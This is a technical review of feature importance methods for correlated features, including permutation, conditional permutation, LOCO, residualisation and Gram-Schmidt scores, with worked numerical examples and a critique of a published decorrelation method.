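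When the features were independent, the rankings from all three models matched the weights. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking still matched, but the forest and the neural network ranked those two above the three other features that had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. Shuffling inputs to the true formula would not have caused this error, so the error comes from combining shuffling with a flexible model.

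A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome was X1 plus noise, and X2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with X1, so the training data lay along the diagonal of a square. The shuffled points filled the whole square. A decision tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each. The corner where X1 is high and X2 is low has no training data, so a rectangle that covers it must extend to the diagonal. If the rectangle extends along X2, it reaches cases with a high X1 and the prediction is about right, but if it extends along X1, it reaches cases with a low X1 and the prediction is far too low. The forest averages many trees, and its prediction in that corner depends on X2 even though the outcome does not.

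Hooker and Mentch found a different problem with neural networks. When they trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied much more away from the diagonal. This variation makes predictions change sharply when a feature is shuffled, which inflates the feature's importance score.

In a version of the ten-feature simulation where the two correlated features had a weight of 0.8, increasing the sample size removed the error only when the correlation was low. When the correlation was high, the two features moved down the ranking as the sample grew, but they still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

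Hooker and Mentch judged the rankings by the features' weights, but the rankings can also be judged by the true conditional scores. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature simulation and calculated these scores in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. At a correlation of 0.9, the score of each correlated feature falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332, below the 0.0438 of the feature with a weight of 0.5. The two correlated features therefore belong near the bottom of the ranking by conditional score. They belong in the middle by weight, but the forest put them near the top.

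In the rerun, shuffling inflated the two scores only for the forest. The neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features, so the earlier result for neural networks probably depends on how they were trained. Conditional redrawing brought the linear model's and neural network's scores close to the true conditional values, while the forest's scores varied more.

Borgonovo and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records of house values. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the house values is only about 84. Redrawing the feature conditionally raised the error by 0.72. Marginal Shapley values for the same model also relied on unrealistic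 predictions, including one of minus $1 million for a house worth $8,800. The random forest was much less affected, presumably because its predictions are averages of observed outcomes and can't fall outside their range.

Shuffling does not always overstate a correlated feature's importance. Khan and colleagues simulated a more complicated outcome, with interactions and curved effects, and fitted XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They trained it on samples of up to 50,000 cases and compared its permutation scores with the true values. The features X1 and X5 had a true score of 8 in every version of the simulation.

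- With independent features, the estimates were too low in small samples and approached 8 as the samples grew.
- With a correlation of 0.9 between X1 and X5, the score for X5 was too high for samples of 2,000 to 25,000 and came close to 8 only at 50,000.
- When X1 depended on five other features, which together predicted it with a correlation of 0.93, its score was too low at every sample size.

Khan and colleagues suggest that XGBoost's predictions at unfamiliar points can stay close to the original predictions, which would explain the low scores. If a prediction changes only half as much as the true regression function, the squared change is a quarter of what it should be. Their third result also shows that a feature can be hard to score even without a near-duplicate, if several other features together predict it well.

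Altmann compared permutation importance with LOCO on simulated data with four equally important features. As the correlation between two of them rose from 0 to 0.99, their permutation scores in a random forest rose relative to the others, while their LOCO scores fell until removing either one made almost no difference. The fall in LOCO is correct for a measure of added importance, since either feature can replace the other, but the rise in permutation importance is an error caused by extrapolation.

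Hooker and Mentch trained a forest to predict hourly bike rentals and found that temperature ranked high by permutation importance but low when they refitted the model with temperature shuffled. They present this gap as a practical consequence of extrapolation. However, a feature that overlaps with others would rank lower after refitting even if the model never extrapolated badly, so the example cannot show how much of the gap is error.

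### False positives

Permutation importance can also give a positive score to a feature that adds nothing. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion show in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* that this happens even when both the model and the true relationship are linear, so it can happen without the erratic predictions of a forest.

Suppose the truth is Y = 3X1 + noise, X1 and X2 have the usual correlation of 0.8, and a finite training sample gives the slightly wrong model 2.9X1 + 0.1X2. On real cases, the errors in the two coefficients add only 0.004 to the squared error, because X2 tends to be high when X1 is high and the errors largely offset each other. Shuffling X2 stops them from offsetting and raises the added error to 0.02, so X2 gets a score of 0.016. Testing the same model on more cases makes this score more precise but doesn't move it toward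 zero, so X2 will eventually be found important in a statistical test.

With a correct conditional redraw, the average score is exactly zero. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known, so the redrawn data have the same joint distribution as the original data, and any model has the same expected error on both.

Chamma and colleagues tested this with deep neural networks on simulated data with 300 cases and 100 features. The features were in ten blocks, with a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 within each block. Five features, each from a different block, determined the outcome through a nonlinear formula. The test was set to flag 5% of the irrelevant features by chance. Ordinary shuffling flagged more than 5% as the correlation rose, while conditional permutation kept to that rate at every correlation. The same happened in further simulations with a correlation of 0.8, samples of 100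 to 1,000 cases and five kinds of outcome.

However, in the first simulation the two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones. Conditional permutation mainly improved the choice of where to cut off the ranked list. This matters a lot to a researcher who wants to report which features have an effect, but less to someone who only needs a rough ordering.

### Redrawing a feature from its residuals

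Conditional permutation requires draws from the distribution of a feature given all the others, which analysts rarely know. Chamma and colleagues construct them from residuals:

1. Predict the feature from the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in each case to get the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across cases.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new case.

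For example, a case with x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 1 has a predicted x1 of 0.8 and so a residual of 0.5. If it receives a residual of −0.2 from another case, its new x1 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The shuffling changes only the part of X1 that X2 does not predict. Chamma and colleagues made the predictions with a random forest, repeated the shuffling many times and averaged the resulting scores.

This procedure assumes that the residual is independent of the other features. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, call this "additive innovation". They prove that, under this assumption, the distribution of the redrawn values approaches the correct one as the sample grows, provided that the predictions of the feature also become accurate. Jointly Gaussian features, like those in the running example, always meet the assumption, so the method is valid there.

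Shuffling residuals can produce unrealistic values even when the residuals are uncorrelated with the other features. Suppose incomes vary widely among older people but little among the young. Income residuals can be uncorrelated with age, but shuffling them would give many young people incomes that hardly any young person has. The method also fails for yes-or-no features. If a case has a 90% chance of a "yes", coded as 1, based on its other features, and it receives a residual of 0.8 from another case, its new value is 1.7 rather than 0 or 1. Chamma and colleagues avoid such values by training a random forest to predict the feature and drawing the new value from the training cases that end up in the same part of a tree.

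Residuals can produce impossible values even with two uniform features. Borgonovo and colleagues found that when two such features between 0 and 1 had a correlation of 0.95, some redrawn values fell outside that range. They solve this by converting each feature to a Gaussian scale by rank, redrawing it there from residuals and converting it back, which always keeps the new values within the feature's observed range. They prove that the joint distribution is also right if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly Gaussian after such a conversion. This condition can fail too, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues caution that samplers based on Gaussian copulas often perform poorly because the correlations are hard to estimate.

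### Choosing between LOCO and conditional permutation

LOCO and conditional permutation estimate the same quantity, so the choice between them is mostly practical. LOCO needs a new model of the outcome for each feature, while conditional permutation needs a model of each feature given the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the relationships among features are often simpler than their relationship to the outcome. A small, fast model may therefore be enough for conditional permutation. Analysts can also train it on cases without a known outcome, which are usually cheaper to collect.

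Estimation errors affect the two measures differently. In the example, the full model, fitted as 2.9X1 + 0.1X2, has an excess error of 0.004. If refitting without X2 gives the true formula, 3X1, the LOCO score of X2 is −0.004. If it gives 2.9X1, the smaller model has an excess error of 0.01 and the score is 0.006. LOCO gives the correct score of zero only if the two models have equal excess errors, which is not guaranteed because they are trained separately.

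For a feature that adds nothing, conditional permutation needs only one of its two models to be good. The score is zero on average if the redraws are correct, even with a poor model of the outcome, and it is zero if the model of the outcome ignores the feature, even with poor redraws. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness, and also show that in linear settings the bias of conditional permutation shrinks quadratically, while that of LOCO shrinks only linearly. These results are a good reason to prefer conditional permutation for deciding which features matter at all. They are less useful for judging how large the scores of relevant features should be, since those still depend on an accurate model of the outcome.

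Both measures are designed to give little credit to proxies, features that are merely correlated with the ones that drive the outcome. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, tested this for LOCO on simulated household electricity use, where four features drove the output and the rest were proxies or noise. They also tested Shapley effects, which divide the explained variance among all features, and their own method, MCIR, which measures how much information a feature carries about a model's output beyond a few closely related features.

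| Measure | Share of the four drivers in the top four | Share of importance given to proxies | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 78% | 0.9% | 1.8 seconds |
| MCIR | 83% | 1.3% | 0.07 seconds |
| Shapley effects | 38% | 66% | 14.3 seconds |

These are averages over ten runs. MCIR's lead over LOCO in finding the drivers is small compared with its variation between runs, so MCIR's clearer advantage is speed. Shapley effects gave most of the importance to proxies, but removing features in the order of their Shapley effects reduced accuracy faster than removing them in LOCO's order. This can happen because LOCO scores each feature assuming that all the others remain available, which is no longer true after the first removal.

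## What do residualisation and Gram-Schmidt compute?

Conditional permutation shuffles a feature's residuals and then adds the predicted part back. Residualisation discards the predicted part and uses the residual in place of the feature. Analysts residualise either a single feature or all of them in turn, and the second procedure is called Gram-Schmidt. Neither changes the predictions of a linear model, because the new features contain the same information as the old ones. However, both change how the coefficients and the explained variance are spread over the features.

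### Residuals as projections

We can picture variables with mean 0 as arrows. The length of an arrow is the variable's standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the variables. X1 and X2 are arrows of length 1, about 37 degrees apart, and uncorrelated variables are at right angles. The geometry is exact because covariance is an inner product, meaning it follows the same rules as the dot product of ordinary vectors. *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends* (Gerstorfer, Krieg and Hahn-Klimroth, 2023) calls this the most important observation behind using Gram-Schmidt on features.

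To predict X1 from X2 by least squares, we drop a perpendicular from the tip of X1 to the line along X2. It lands at

Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X2) × X2 = 0.8X2

which is the projection of X1 on X2. What remains is the residual, R1 = X1 − 0.8X2. It is at right angles to X2, so Pythagoras' theorem applies, and X1's variance of 1 splits into 0.64 for the projection and 0.36 for the residual. At a correlation of 0.99, the two arrows would almost coincide and the residual would keep only 2% of the variance.

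We project onto the plane containing both arrows when there are two other features, and onto the set of all the features' weighted sums when there are more.

### The coefficient stays, the explained variance shrinks

Suppose we want X1's coefficient in a linear regression of Y on X1 and any number of other features. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, we can get it in two steps:

1. Regress X1 on the other features and keep the residual.
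2. Regress Y on that residual alone. The slope is X1's coefficient in the full regression.

In the running example, X1 = R1 + 0.8X2, so we can rewrite the outcome as

Y = 3X1 + X2 + noise = 3R1 + 3.4X2 + noise

R1 is uncorrelated with X2 and with the noise, so neither affects the slope of Y on R1, which is 3. Regressing Y on the raw X1 gives a slope of 3.8 because X1 is correlated with X2.

R1 has the right coefficient, but it explains only 3.24 of the variance in Y, which is X1's added importance. Residualisation doesn't change the coefficient, which is the change in Y per unit of the feature. Explained variance also depends on how much the feature varies, and R1 varies much less than X1. If we rescale R1 to a variance of 1, its coefficient becomes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the square of that is again 3.24.

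Basu (2023) traces the theorem's history in *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem* and adds Yule, who had the result in 1907, to the names of Frisch and Waugh (1933) and Lovell (1963). Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, stresses that the theorem is pure algebra and holds for any dataset, however the data were generated. For the same reason, he warns against taking "holding the other features constant" too literally. Subtracting a prediction is arithmetic on recorded values, and actually holding a feature constant requires an experiment.

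Many statements of the theorem also include residualising Y on the other features. The slope is the same with or without this step, as Ding shows, but the step changes the variance to be explained and therefore the share that R1 explains. If the noise has variance 1, the raw Y has variance 15.8 and R1 explains 3.24 of it, or 21%. Residualising Y on X2 removes 3.4X2 and leaves 3R1 + noise, which has variance 4.24, and R1 explains 76% of that. Both percentages are correct, but an analyst who reports either has to state which variance it refers to.

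### Why the other feature's coefficient changes

Analysts often put a residualised feature into a model next to the others in their raw form. The residualised feature keeps its original coefficient, but the coefficients of the features it was residualised on change. With R1 and the raw X2 in the model, R1 has X1's old coefficient of 3, while X2's coefficient rises from 1 to 3.4.

| Features in the regression | Coefficients | Explained variance |
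|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 3 and 1 | 14.8 |
| R1 alone | 3 | 3.24 |
| X2 alone | 3.4 | 11.56 |
| R1 and X2 | 3 and 3.4 | 14.8 |

This is because R1 is now held fixed instead of X1. When X2 rises by 1 and X1 stays fixed, the prediction rises by 1. When X2 rises by 1 and R1 stays fixed, X1 has to rise by 0.8, so the prediction rises by 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4. X2 is therefore credited with the whole part that the two features share. In the case (1, 1), R1 is 0.2, so the prediction of 4 splits into 0.6 for R1 and 3.4 for X2. Asymmetric Shapley values gave the same split under the assumption that X2 drives X1.

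X2 would also have a coefficient of 3.4 if it were the only feature. *The Raise Regression* (2021) gives the general formula, in which the residualised feature keeps its coefficient from the full regression and the others take the coefficients they would have if that feature were absent. *Residualization* (García, Salmerón and colleagues, 2020) recommends the procedure for regressions with strongly correlated features, partly because it isolates the effect of the residualised feature. This fairly describes R1's coefficient, but X2's coefficient now includes an effect that runs through X1, which a reader who sees only the fitted model could easily miss.

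### Gram-Schmidt step by step

Gram-Schmidt residualises the features one after another in a fixed order, F1, F2 and so on:

W1 = F1

Wj = Fj − sum over all i < j of [ Cov(Fj, Wi) / Var(Wi) ] × Wi

Each term in the sum is the projection of Fj on one of the earlier residuals. Those residuals are already uncorrelated with each other, so we can subtract the projections separately. Ding describes the procedure as a sequence of least-squares regressions. (The formula in Gerstorfer and colleagues' paper has a slip, with Cov(Fj, Fj) and Fj where Var(Wi) and Wi belong. Taken literally, it would turn X2 into 0.2X2, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with X1.)

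A third feature shows why the sum uses the residuals instead of the original features. Let X3 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with both X1 and X2. In the order X1, X2, X3, the second residual is W2 = X2 − 0.8X1, with variance 0.36. Its covariance with X3 is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12, so its slope is 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3, and

W3 = X3 − 0.6X1 − (1/3)(X2 − 0.8X1) = X3 − (1/3)X1 − (1/3)X2

This is the residual from regressing X3 on X1 and X2 together. Subtracting 0.6X1 and 0.6X2 from X3 instead would remove the overlap between X1 and X2 twice, and the result would be negatively correlated with both.

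Ding notes that the statistics program R fits linear models through the QR decomposition, which is Gram-Schmidt with each residual rescaled to length 1. The order of the features doesn't affect the coefficients, because R converts the results back to the original features, but it does matter when someone interprets these residuals themselves.

### The first place and the last place

With two features there are two possible orders. Since the new features are uncorrelated, the variance that each explains is its squared coefficient times its variance:

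| Order | Outcome in the new features | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 3.8X1 + (X2 − 0.8X1) + noise | 14.44 | 0.36 |
| X2, then X1 | 3.4X2 + 3(X1 − 0.8X2) + noise | 3.24 | 11.56 |

Both rows add up to 14.8, but X1 gets 98% of the explained variance in one order and 22% in the other, even though the data and predictions are the same.

Each of the four scores is either a standalone or an added importance. A feature in first place keeps everything it shares with the others, so its score is its standalone importance. A feature in last place loses everything the others can predict, so its score is its added importance. The score of a feature in between is what it explains beyond the features before it. If X3 joins the running example with a coefficient of zero, X1 scores 14.44 in first place, 8.70 after X3, 3.24 after X2 and 3.04 after both. The score depends on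 which features come earlier but not on their order, so a feature in a group of ten has 2⁹ = 512 possible scores, one for each subset of the other nine.

In *Treatment effects without multicollinearity?*, Cross and Buccola (2024) propose ordering features by when they arose. Education, for example, usually comes before income. If X1 comes before X2 and influences it, the coefficient of X1 is its total effect, 3.8. The last feature's coefficient, here 1, always equals its ordinary regression coefficient. Cross and Buccola prove that the coefficients equal total effects on average if the system is linear and each feature's error averages zero given the features before it. They acknowledge that knowing the order does not protect against unobserved causes, such as a third variable that drives both X1 and X2.

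Cross and Buccola also prove that their coefficients have standard errors no larger than those from ordinary regression. But for a feature that influences later ones, their method estimates the total effect (3.8 in the example), while ordinary regression estimates the direct effect (3). A more precise estimate of the total effect does not help someone who wants the direct effect.

### Correlated inputs in sensitivity analysis

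Researchers who build simulations met the same problem in sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the variance of a simulation's output. The standard measures, the first-order index and the total index, correspond to standalone and added importance, expressed as shares of that variance. When inputs are independent, as the theory assumes, the total index is never smaller than the first-order index. Correlation can reverse this. For X1, the "total" contribution would be 3.24 and the first-order contribution 14.44.

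In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis for models with correlated parameters*, Xu and Gertner (2008) proposed dividing an input's contribution into two parts, which they estimate by linear regression. The uncorrelated part comes from variation that the other inputs cannot explain, and the correlated part comes from variation that the input shares with them. In the running example, X1's total of 14.44 splits into 3.24 uncorrelated and 11.2 correlated, and X2's total of 11.56 splits into 0.36 uncorrelated and 11.2 correlated. The correlated part is the same for both because either feature could explain it.

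This split shows the overlap, but the correlated part can be negative. With a correlation of −0.3, X1 explains 7.29 alone and 8.19 through its residual, so its correlated contribution is −0.9. A negative contribution means that the two inputs partly cancel each other, and it cannot be a share of the variance. In three test cases, Xu and Gertner found that their method works when the output depends roughly linearly on the inputs.

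Mara and Tarantola (2012), in *Variance-based sensitivity indices for models with dependent inputs*, removed that restriction by making the inputs uncorrelated and then applying the usual variance decomposition to the new inputs. Rotating the order of the inputs gives both contributions of every input. With three inputs, the orders (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) put each input first once and last once. Ten inputs need only ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders.

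Chastaing and colleagues (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, object to Gram-Schmidt indices because the new inputs depend on the order of the old ones, so an analyst has to generate many sets of new inputs to interpret the results. This objection is right about the middle places in the order but is weaker for the first and last, because the scores there do not depend on how the other inputs are arranged, and the rotation puts every input in both places.

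*Variance-based sensitivity analysis in the presence of correlated input variables* (Most, 2024) does not need the inputs to be ordered. The usual way to estimate the indices is to draw two independent samples of inputs and swap one column between them, which breaks the correlations just as shuffling does. The paper instead keeps one input's values and rebuilds all the others by adding residuals to predictions made from that input, as in conditional permutation. The rebuilt cases follow the original joint distribution, so the simulation does not have to run on unrealistic inputs, and its output can be any function of them. However, the dependence among the inputs must be linear after each input has been converted to a Gaussian scale.

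### Subtracting a flexible prediction

Gram-Schmidt removes only straight-line dependence. If U has a symmetric distribution around zero, for example, the procedure leaves both U and U² unchanged. The nonlinear version subtracts a flexible prediction instead:

Wj = Fj − (prediction of Fj from W1, ..., Wj−1)

Gerstorfer and colleagues make this prediction with a random forest in one version of their importance score and with ordinary Gram-Schmidt, which is linear, in the other. They consider the linear version easier to understand mathematically but think it may be fragile when the dependence is nonlinear.

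If the prediction is the best possible under squared error, the residual is uncorrelated with every function of the earlier features. Geometrically, we project Fj onto all functions of those features instead of only their weighted sums. The residual can still depend on the earlier features in other ways, as in the example of age and income. For jointly Gaussian features the best prediction is linear, so it gives the same numbers as linear regression in the running example.

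An intermediate version, in *Gram-Schmidt Methods for Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Selection* (Yaghooti, Raviv and Sinopoli, 2023), subtracts projections on a limited family of functions, such as low-degree polynomials. The inner product of two functions is the average of their product. The method is meant to remove redundant features from data without an outcome, and it works as far as the chosen family can describe the redundancy. Another intermediate version, in *Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs Using Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2018), applies Gram-Schmidt to ordered groups of polynomials of a simulation's inputs. This allows the use of observed data without knowing how the inputs depend on each other.

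Flexible predictions can also recover a coefficient that linear residualisation misses. Suppose X2 is Gaussian with variance 1, X1 is X2² plus an independent error with variance 1, and Y = 3X1 + X2² + noise. X1 is uncorrelated with X2, so linear residualisation changes nothing, and the slope of Y on X1 is 3.67. The residual from a flexible prediction of X1 is the independent error, and the slope of Y on it is 3, the coefficient of X1.

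In practice the predictions contain errors, so residualising Y is no longer optional. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes using one lasso to predict X1 and another to predict Y when there are too many other features for ordinary least squares. A lasso shrinks coefficients towards zero. In the running example, suppose it predicts X1 as 0.7X2 instead of 0.8X2. The slope of the raw Y on the faulty residual is 3.84. If we also subtract a slightly wrong prediction from Y, 3.3X2 instead of 3.4X2, the slope is 2.95. The faulty residual still contains a little of X2, but this distorts the slope much less once most of X2's influence is gone from Y. Random forests carry the opposite risk, because they can fit their own training cases so closely that the residuals come out too small. It is therefore safer to predict each case with a forest trained on other cases.

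The order also matters in the nonlinear version, sometimes more than in the linear one. If U comes before U², the residual of U² is zero. If U² comes first, the best prediction of U is zero, so the residual is U itself.

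## How is Gram-Schmidt turned into an importance score?

In a linear model, a feature's added importance is the variance explained by its residual when the feature is placed last. Gerstorfer and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear outcomes by training a random forest on the residuals. They multiply the forest's importance score for the last residual by how well the original feature alone predicts the outcome.

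### Impurity importance

The forest's own measure is impurity importance, the total reduction in the variance of the outcome from splits on a feature, averaged over the trees. A regression tree splits the cases into two groups wherever this most reduces the variance within the groups. Suppose four cases have the outcomes 1, 3, 7 and 9, with a variance of 10. A split on X1 that separates 1 and 3 from 7 and 9 leaves a variance of 1 in each pair, so it contributes a reduction of 9 to the importance of X1. If the tree then splits both pairs on X2, the remaining 1 goes to X2.

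Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves that if the features are independent and their effects add up, this number approaches the variance of each feature's effect, which in a linear model is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The result also requires that the trees stop splitting while their groups still contain many cases. Fully grown trees account for all the variance in the training data, including the noise, and attribute some of it to features that have no effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, show that this bias is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones.

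Correlation can even make useless features score higher than useful ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated the outcome X1 + X2 + noise together with three features that had no effect. X1 and X2 had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair of features had a correlation of 0.8. The three useless features got the highest impurity scores. Each is a good proxy for both X1 and X2, so on its own it explains 2.56 of the outcome's variance, while X1 and X2 explain 2.25 each. The residual of a useless feature on all the others would explain nothing, which is a good reason to residualise before using impurity importance.

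### The algorithm

Gerstorfer and colleagues score a feature as follows:

1. Put the feature last and the others in a random order.
2. Residualise the features in that order. One version subtracts linear Gram-Schmidt projections, and the other subtracts the predictions of a random forest.
3. Train a random forest to predict the outcome from all the residuals.
4. Record the impurity importance of the last residual.
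5. Repeat this for other orders of the earlier features and average the results.
6. Train a forest on the original feature alone, and multiply the average by the correlation between this forest's predictions and the outcome.

Finally, they divide each feature's result by the sum over all features, so that the scores add up to 1.

In the running example, an ideal forest gives each feature's last-place residual an importance equal to the feature's added importance, which is 3.24 for X1 and 0.36 for X2. If the noise has variance 1, the best predictions from X1 alone have a correlation of 0.96 with the outcome, and those from X2 alone have a correlation of 0.86. Multiplying each importance by the matching correlation gives 3.10 and 0.31, and the final scores are 0.91 and 0.09.

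The final division hides how much the features overlap. If their correlation were 0.99, the added importances would fall to 0.18 and 0.02, but the scores would still be about 0.90 and 0.10.

### What averaging over orders changes

With linear Gram-Schmidt, the last residual is the same whatever the order of the earlier features, so the order only changes the forest's other inputs. Suppose X3 has a correlation of 0.6 with both X1 and X2 and a coefficient of zero. With X1 last and R1 as its residual on the other two, the outcome is

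Order X2, X3, X1: 3.4X2 + 0.56(X3 − 0.6X2) + 3R1 + noise

Order X3, X2, X1: 2.4X3 + 3.06(X2 − 0.6X3) + 3R1 + noise

R1 and its coefficient are the same in both forms. Trees fit the first form more easily because X2 accounts for nearly everything apart from R1. Averaging therefore smooths out the forest's errors. Unlike a Shapley value, it does not average over different sets of known features.

Perfect nonlinear predictions would also leave the same last residual in every order, because the earlier features can be reconstructed one by one from their residuals. Real forests make different errors in each order, so averaging over orders matters more in the forest version. It also takes a lot of computation. With six features and 50 orders for each, one run needs 300 forests to score the residuals and another 1,500 to compute them.

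Residualising can also create interactions that the outcome did not have. If there are only two features, the outcome is X1² plus noise and we replace X1 with 0.8X2 + R1, the square becomes

0.64X2² + 1.6X2R1 + R1²

The product of X2 and R1 accounts for 46% of the explained variance, so Scornet's result for additive effects does not apply. For outcomes that are products of features, Scornet shows that two trees can divide the cases in the same way and still give the features different importances, because they made the splits in a different order.

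### Multiplying by standalone accuracy

In a linear model with Gaussian features, the final score is proportional to the added importance times the square root of the standalone importance. Suppose instead that X3 is independent of the other two features, with variance 1 and a coefficient of 2:

| Feature | Standalone importance | Added importance | Share of the added importances | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
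| X1 | 14.44 | 3.24 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| X2 | 11.56 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| X3 | 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

X3 adds the most to the other features, but X1 gets the highest score because it is a better predictor alone. Someone who sees only the score of 0.57 can't tell how much of it reflects each property. Multiplying also gives a score of zero to features that matter only in combination, such as the two coins in the earlier example.

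Multiplying by the correlation could still help lower the scores of features whose residuals are only noise, but that depends on computing the correlation on held-out cases, which the published algorithm does not require. A fully grown forest nearly reproduces the outcomes of its own training cases, even from a column of random numbers. On those cases the correlation would be about 0.9 or more for any continuous feature, so multiplying by it would change the scores very little.

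### Tests on artificial data

Gerstorfer and colleagues created two artificial datasets of 100 cases each. X0, X1 and X2 are independent Gaussian features with standard deviations of 3, 2 and 1. Three more features are noisy copies of X0:

- A0 is X0 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives it a correlation of 0.95 with X0.
- A1 is X0 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, so X0 accounts for only 8% of its variance.
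- A2 is X0² plus noise with a standard deviation of 10.

In one dataset the outcome is 4X0^1.5 + 2X1 + 0.5X2², and in the other it is only 4X0^1.5. The copies add no information about the outcome beyond X0, so their true added importance is zero.

These datasets can't be reproduced from the description. X0 is negative in about half the cases, and a negative number raised to the power 1.5 has no real value. The preprint and the journal article print the same formula, and neither explains what happened to those cases. Whether they were dropped, made positive or given back their sign afterwards, X0's term has a variance of at least 370, compared with 16 for X1's and 0.5 for X2's. In both versions, the caption of the figure with the results also swaps the two outcome formulas. It is therefore safest to rely on the findings that the text reports for the artificial data as a whole:

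- The Gram-Schmidt and forest versions gave very similar scores, perhaps, as Gerstorfer and colleagues note, because the noise was simply added to the features.
- Both versions gave X0 and A0 roughly equal scores, and so did permutation importance.
- A1 scored significantly higher in both versions than in permutation importance.
- Ordinary impurity importance gave every feature the same score.

The last finding is hard to believe. X0 almost determines the outcome, so it should get most of the importance when trees can split on it. The text also states that all the scores ranked A0 above X1 and X2, which can't be true of impurity importance if its scores were equal. This contradiction is in both versions and weakens the conclusion that the residual scores handle highly correlated features much better than impurity importance.

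The residual scores were also poor measures of added importance. They should have separated X0, which adds something to its copies, from A0, which adds nothing to X0. X1 should rank above A0 where X1 affects the outcome.

Gerstorfer and colleagues recommend residual scores for highly dependent features, partly because some weakly informative features scored higher than they did with permutation importance. Higher scores would be an advantage for X1 and X2, which affect the outcome. But A1 also scored higher, even though linear residualisation leaves only its own noise, apart from small estimation errors. A1's higher score therefore counts against the recommendation.

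A likely cause is the bias that Li and colleagues describe, in which deep trees assign importance to noise. The final division would then enlarge the error. Even X0 keeps only about a tenth of its variance once A0 is known, so the added importances of the related features are all small, and a little importance assigned to noise becomes a sizeable share. The multiplication should have limited the damage, because on new cases no prediction from A1 alone can have a correlation above 0.29 with an outcome that depends only on X0. A1 gained anyway, so the correlations may have been computed on the training cases. Adding a column of random numbers to the data would have shown how much importance a useless feature gets.

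The misprinted Gram-Schmidt formula, which is also in both versions, raises a further doubt because it only rescales each feature. Scornet points out that rescaling does not affect trees, which use only the order of a feature's values. Code that followed the printed formula would therefore have produced ordinary impurity importance multiplied by the standalone correlation. However, the Gram-Schmidt scores on real data differed clearly from the impurity scores, which suggests that the code used a correct projection.

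### Fish and houses

The first real dataset comes from a fish market, and the task was to predict a fish's length from its weight, height and width. All the importance measures ranked weight first and gave some importance to all three features. Only linear Gram-Schmidt gave weight a significantly larger score and clearly ranked height second.

A likely reason is that a fish's weight grows roughly with the product of its length, height and width. Subtracting a straight-line prediction leaves some of this curved dependence in the residual, and a forest can remove more of it. But once we know a fish's height and width, its weight is very informative about its length, so a high score for weight need not be wrong. Sampling many orders was pointless here, because with three features only two orders put a given feature last.

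The second dataset has nine features of California areas from the 1990 census, and the outcome is median house value. Forest residuals, impurity importance and permutation importance all ranked median income first, followed by proximity to the ocean and then by latitude and longitude. Linear Gram-Schmidt also ranked median income first but gave the other features similar scores. Population scored lower with forest residuals than with impurity or permutation importance. This makes sense for a measure of added importance, because an area's population tends to rise with its number of rooms and households. Nobody knows the correct scores for either real dataset, so these comparisons show that the choice of residual matters but not which choice is better.

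Gerstorfer and colleagues also studied the direction of each feature's effect. In the fish data, a linear model gave height a negative coefficient, although taller fish tend to be longer. The researchers regard such coefficients as potentially very misleading. But this coefficient is the slope of length on height's residual, the same residual that linear Gram-Schmidt uses to score height. Its negative sign means that, among fish of equal weight and width, taller ones tend to be shorter in length.

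The journal article uses 50 sampled orders per feature instead of 20 and adds datasets with uniform noise. It also adds a score that refits the forest without each feature and divides the error without the feature by the error with it. A useless feature therefore scores 1 instead of 0 before normalisation. If removing one of three features doubles the error and removing either of the others leaves it unchanged, the normalised scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the two features that add nothing get half the importance.

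### Other remedies for correlated features in forests

*Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* (2023) describes a simpler use of residuals. The method replaces one feature with its residual, leaves the others unchanged, refits the forest and compares the feature's permutation importance before and after. In the running example, replacing X1 with R1 lowers X1's score from 18 to 6.48, which is its conditional permutation score, and raises X2's score from 2 to 23.12.

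The method also includes a significance test, which Gerstorfer and colleagues' score lacks. The test repeats the analysis on 100 random subsamples and checks whether the residual's importance is reliably above zero. In simulations with a linear outcome and a feature that added nothing, it gave a false positive in 2% to 3% of datasets, below the permitted 5%. The rate reached 7% in some simulations with a yes-or-no outcome.

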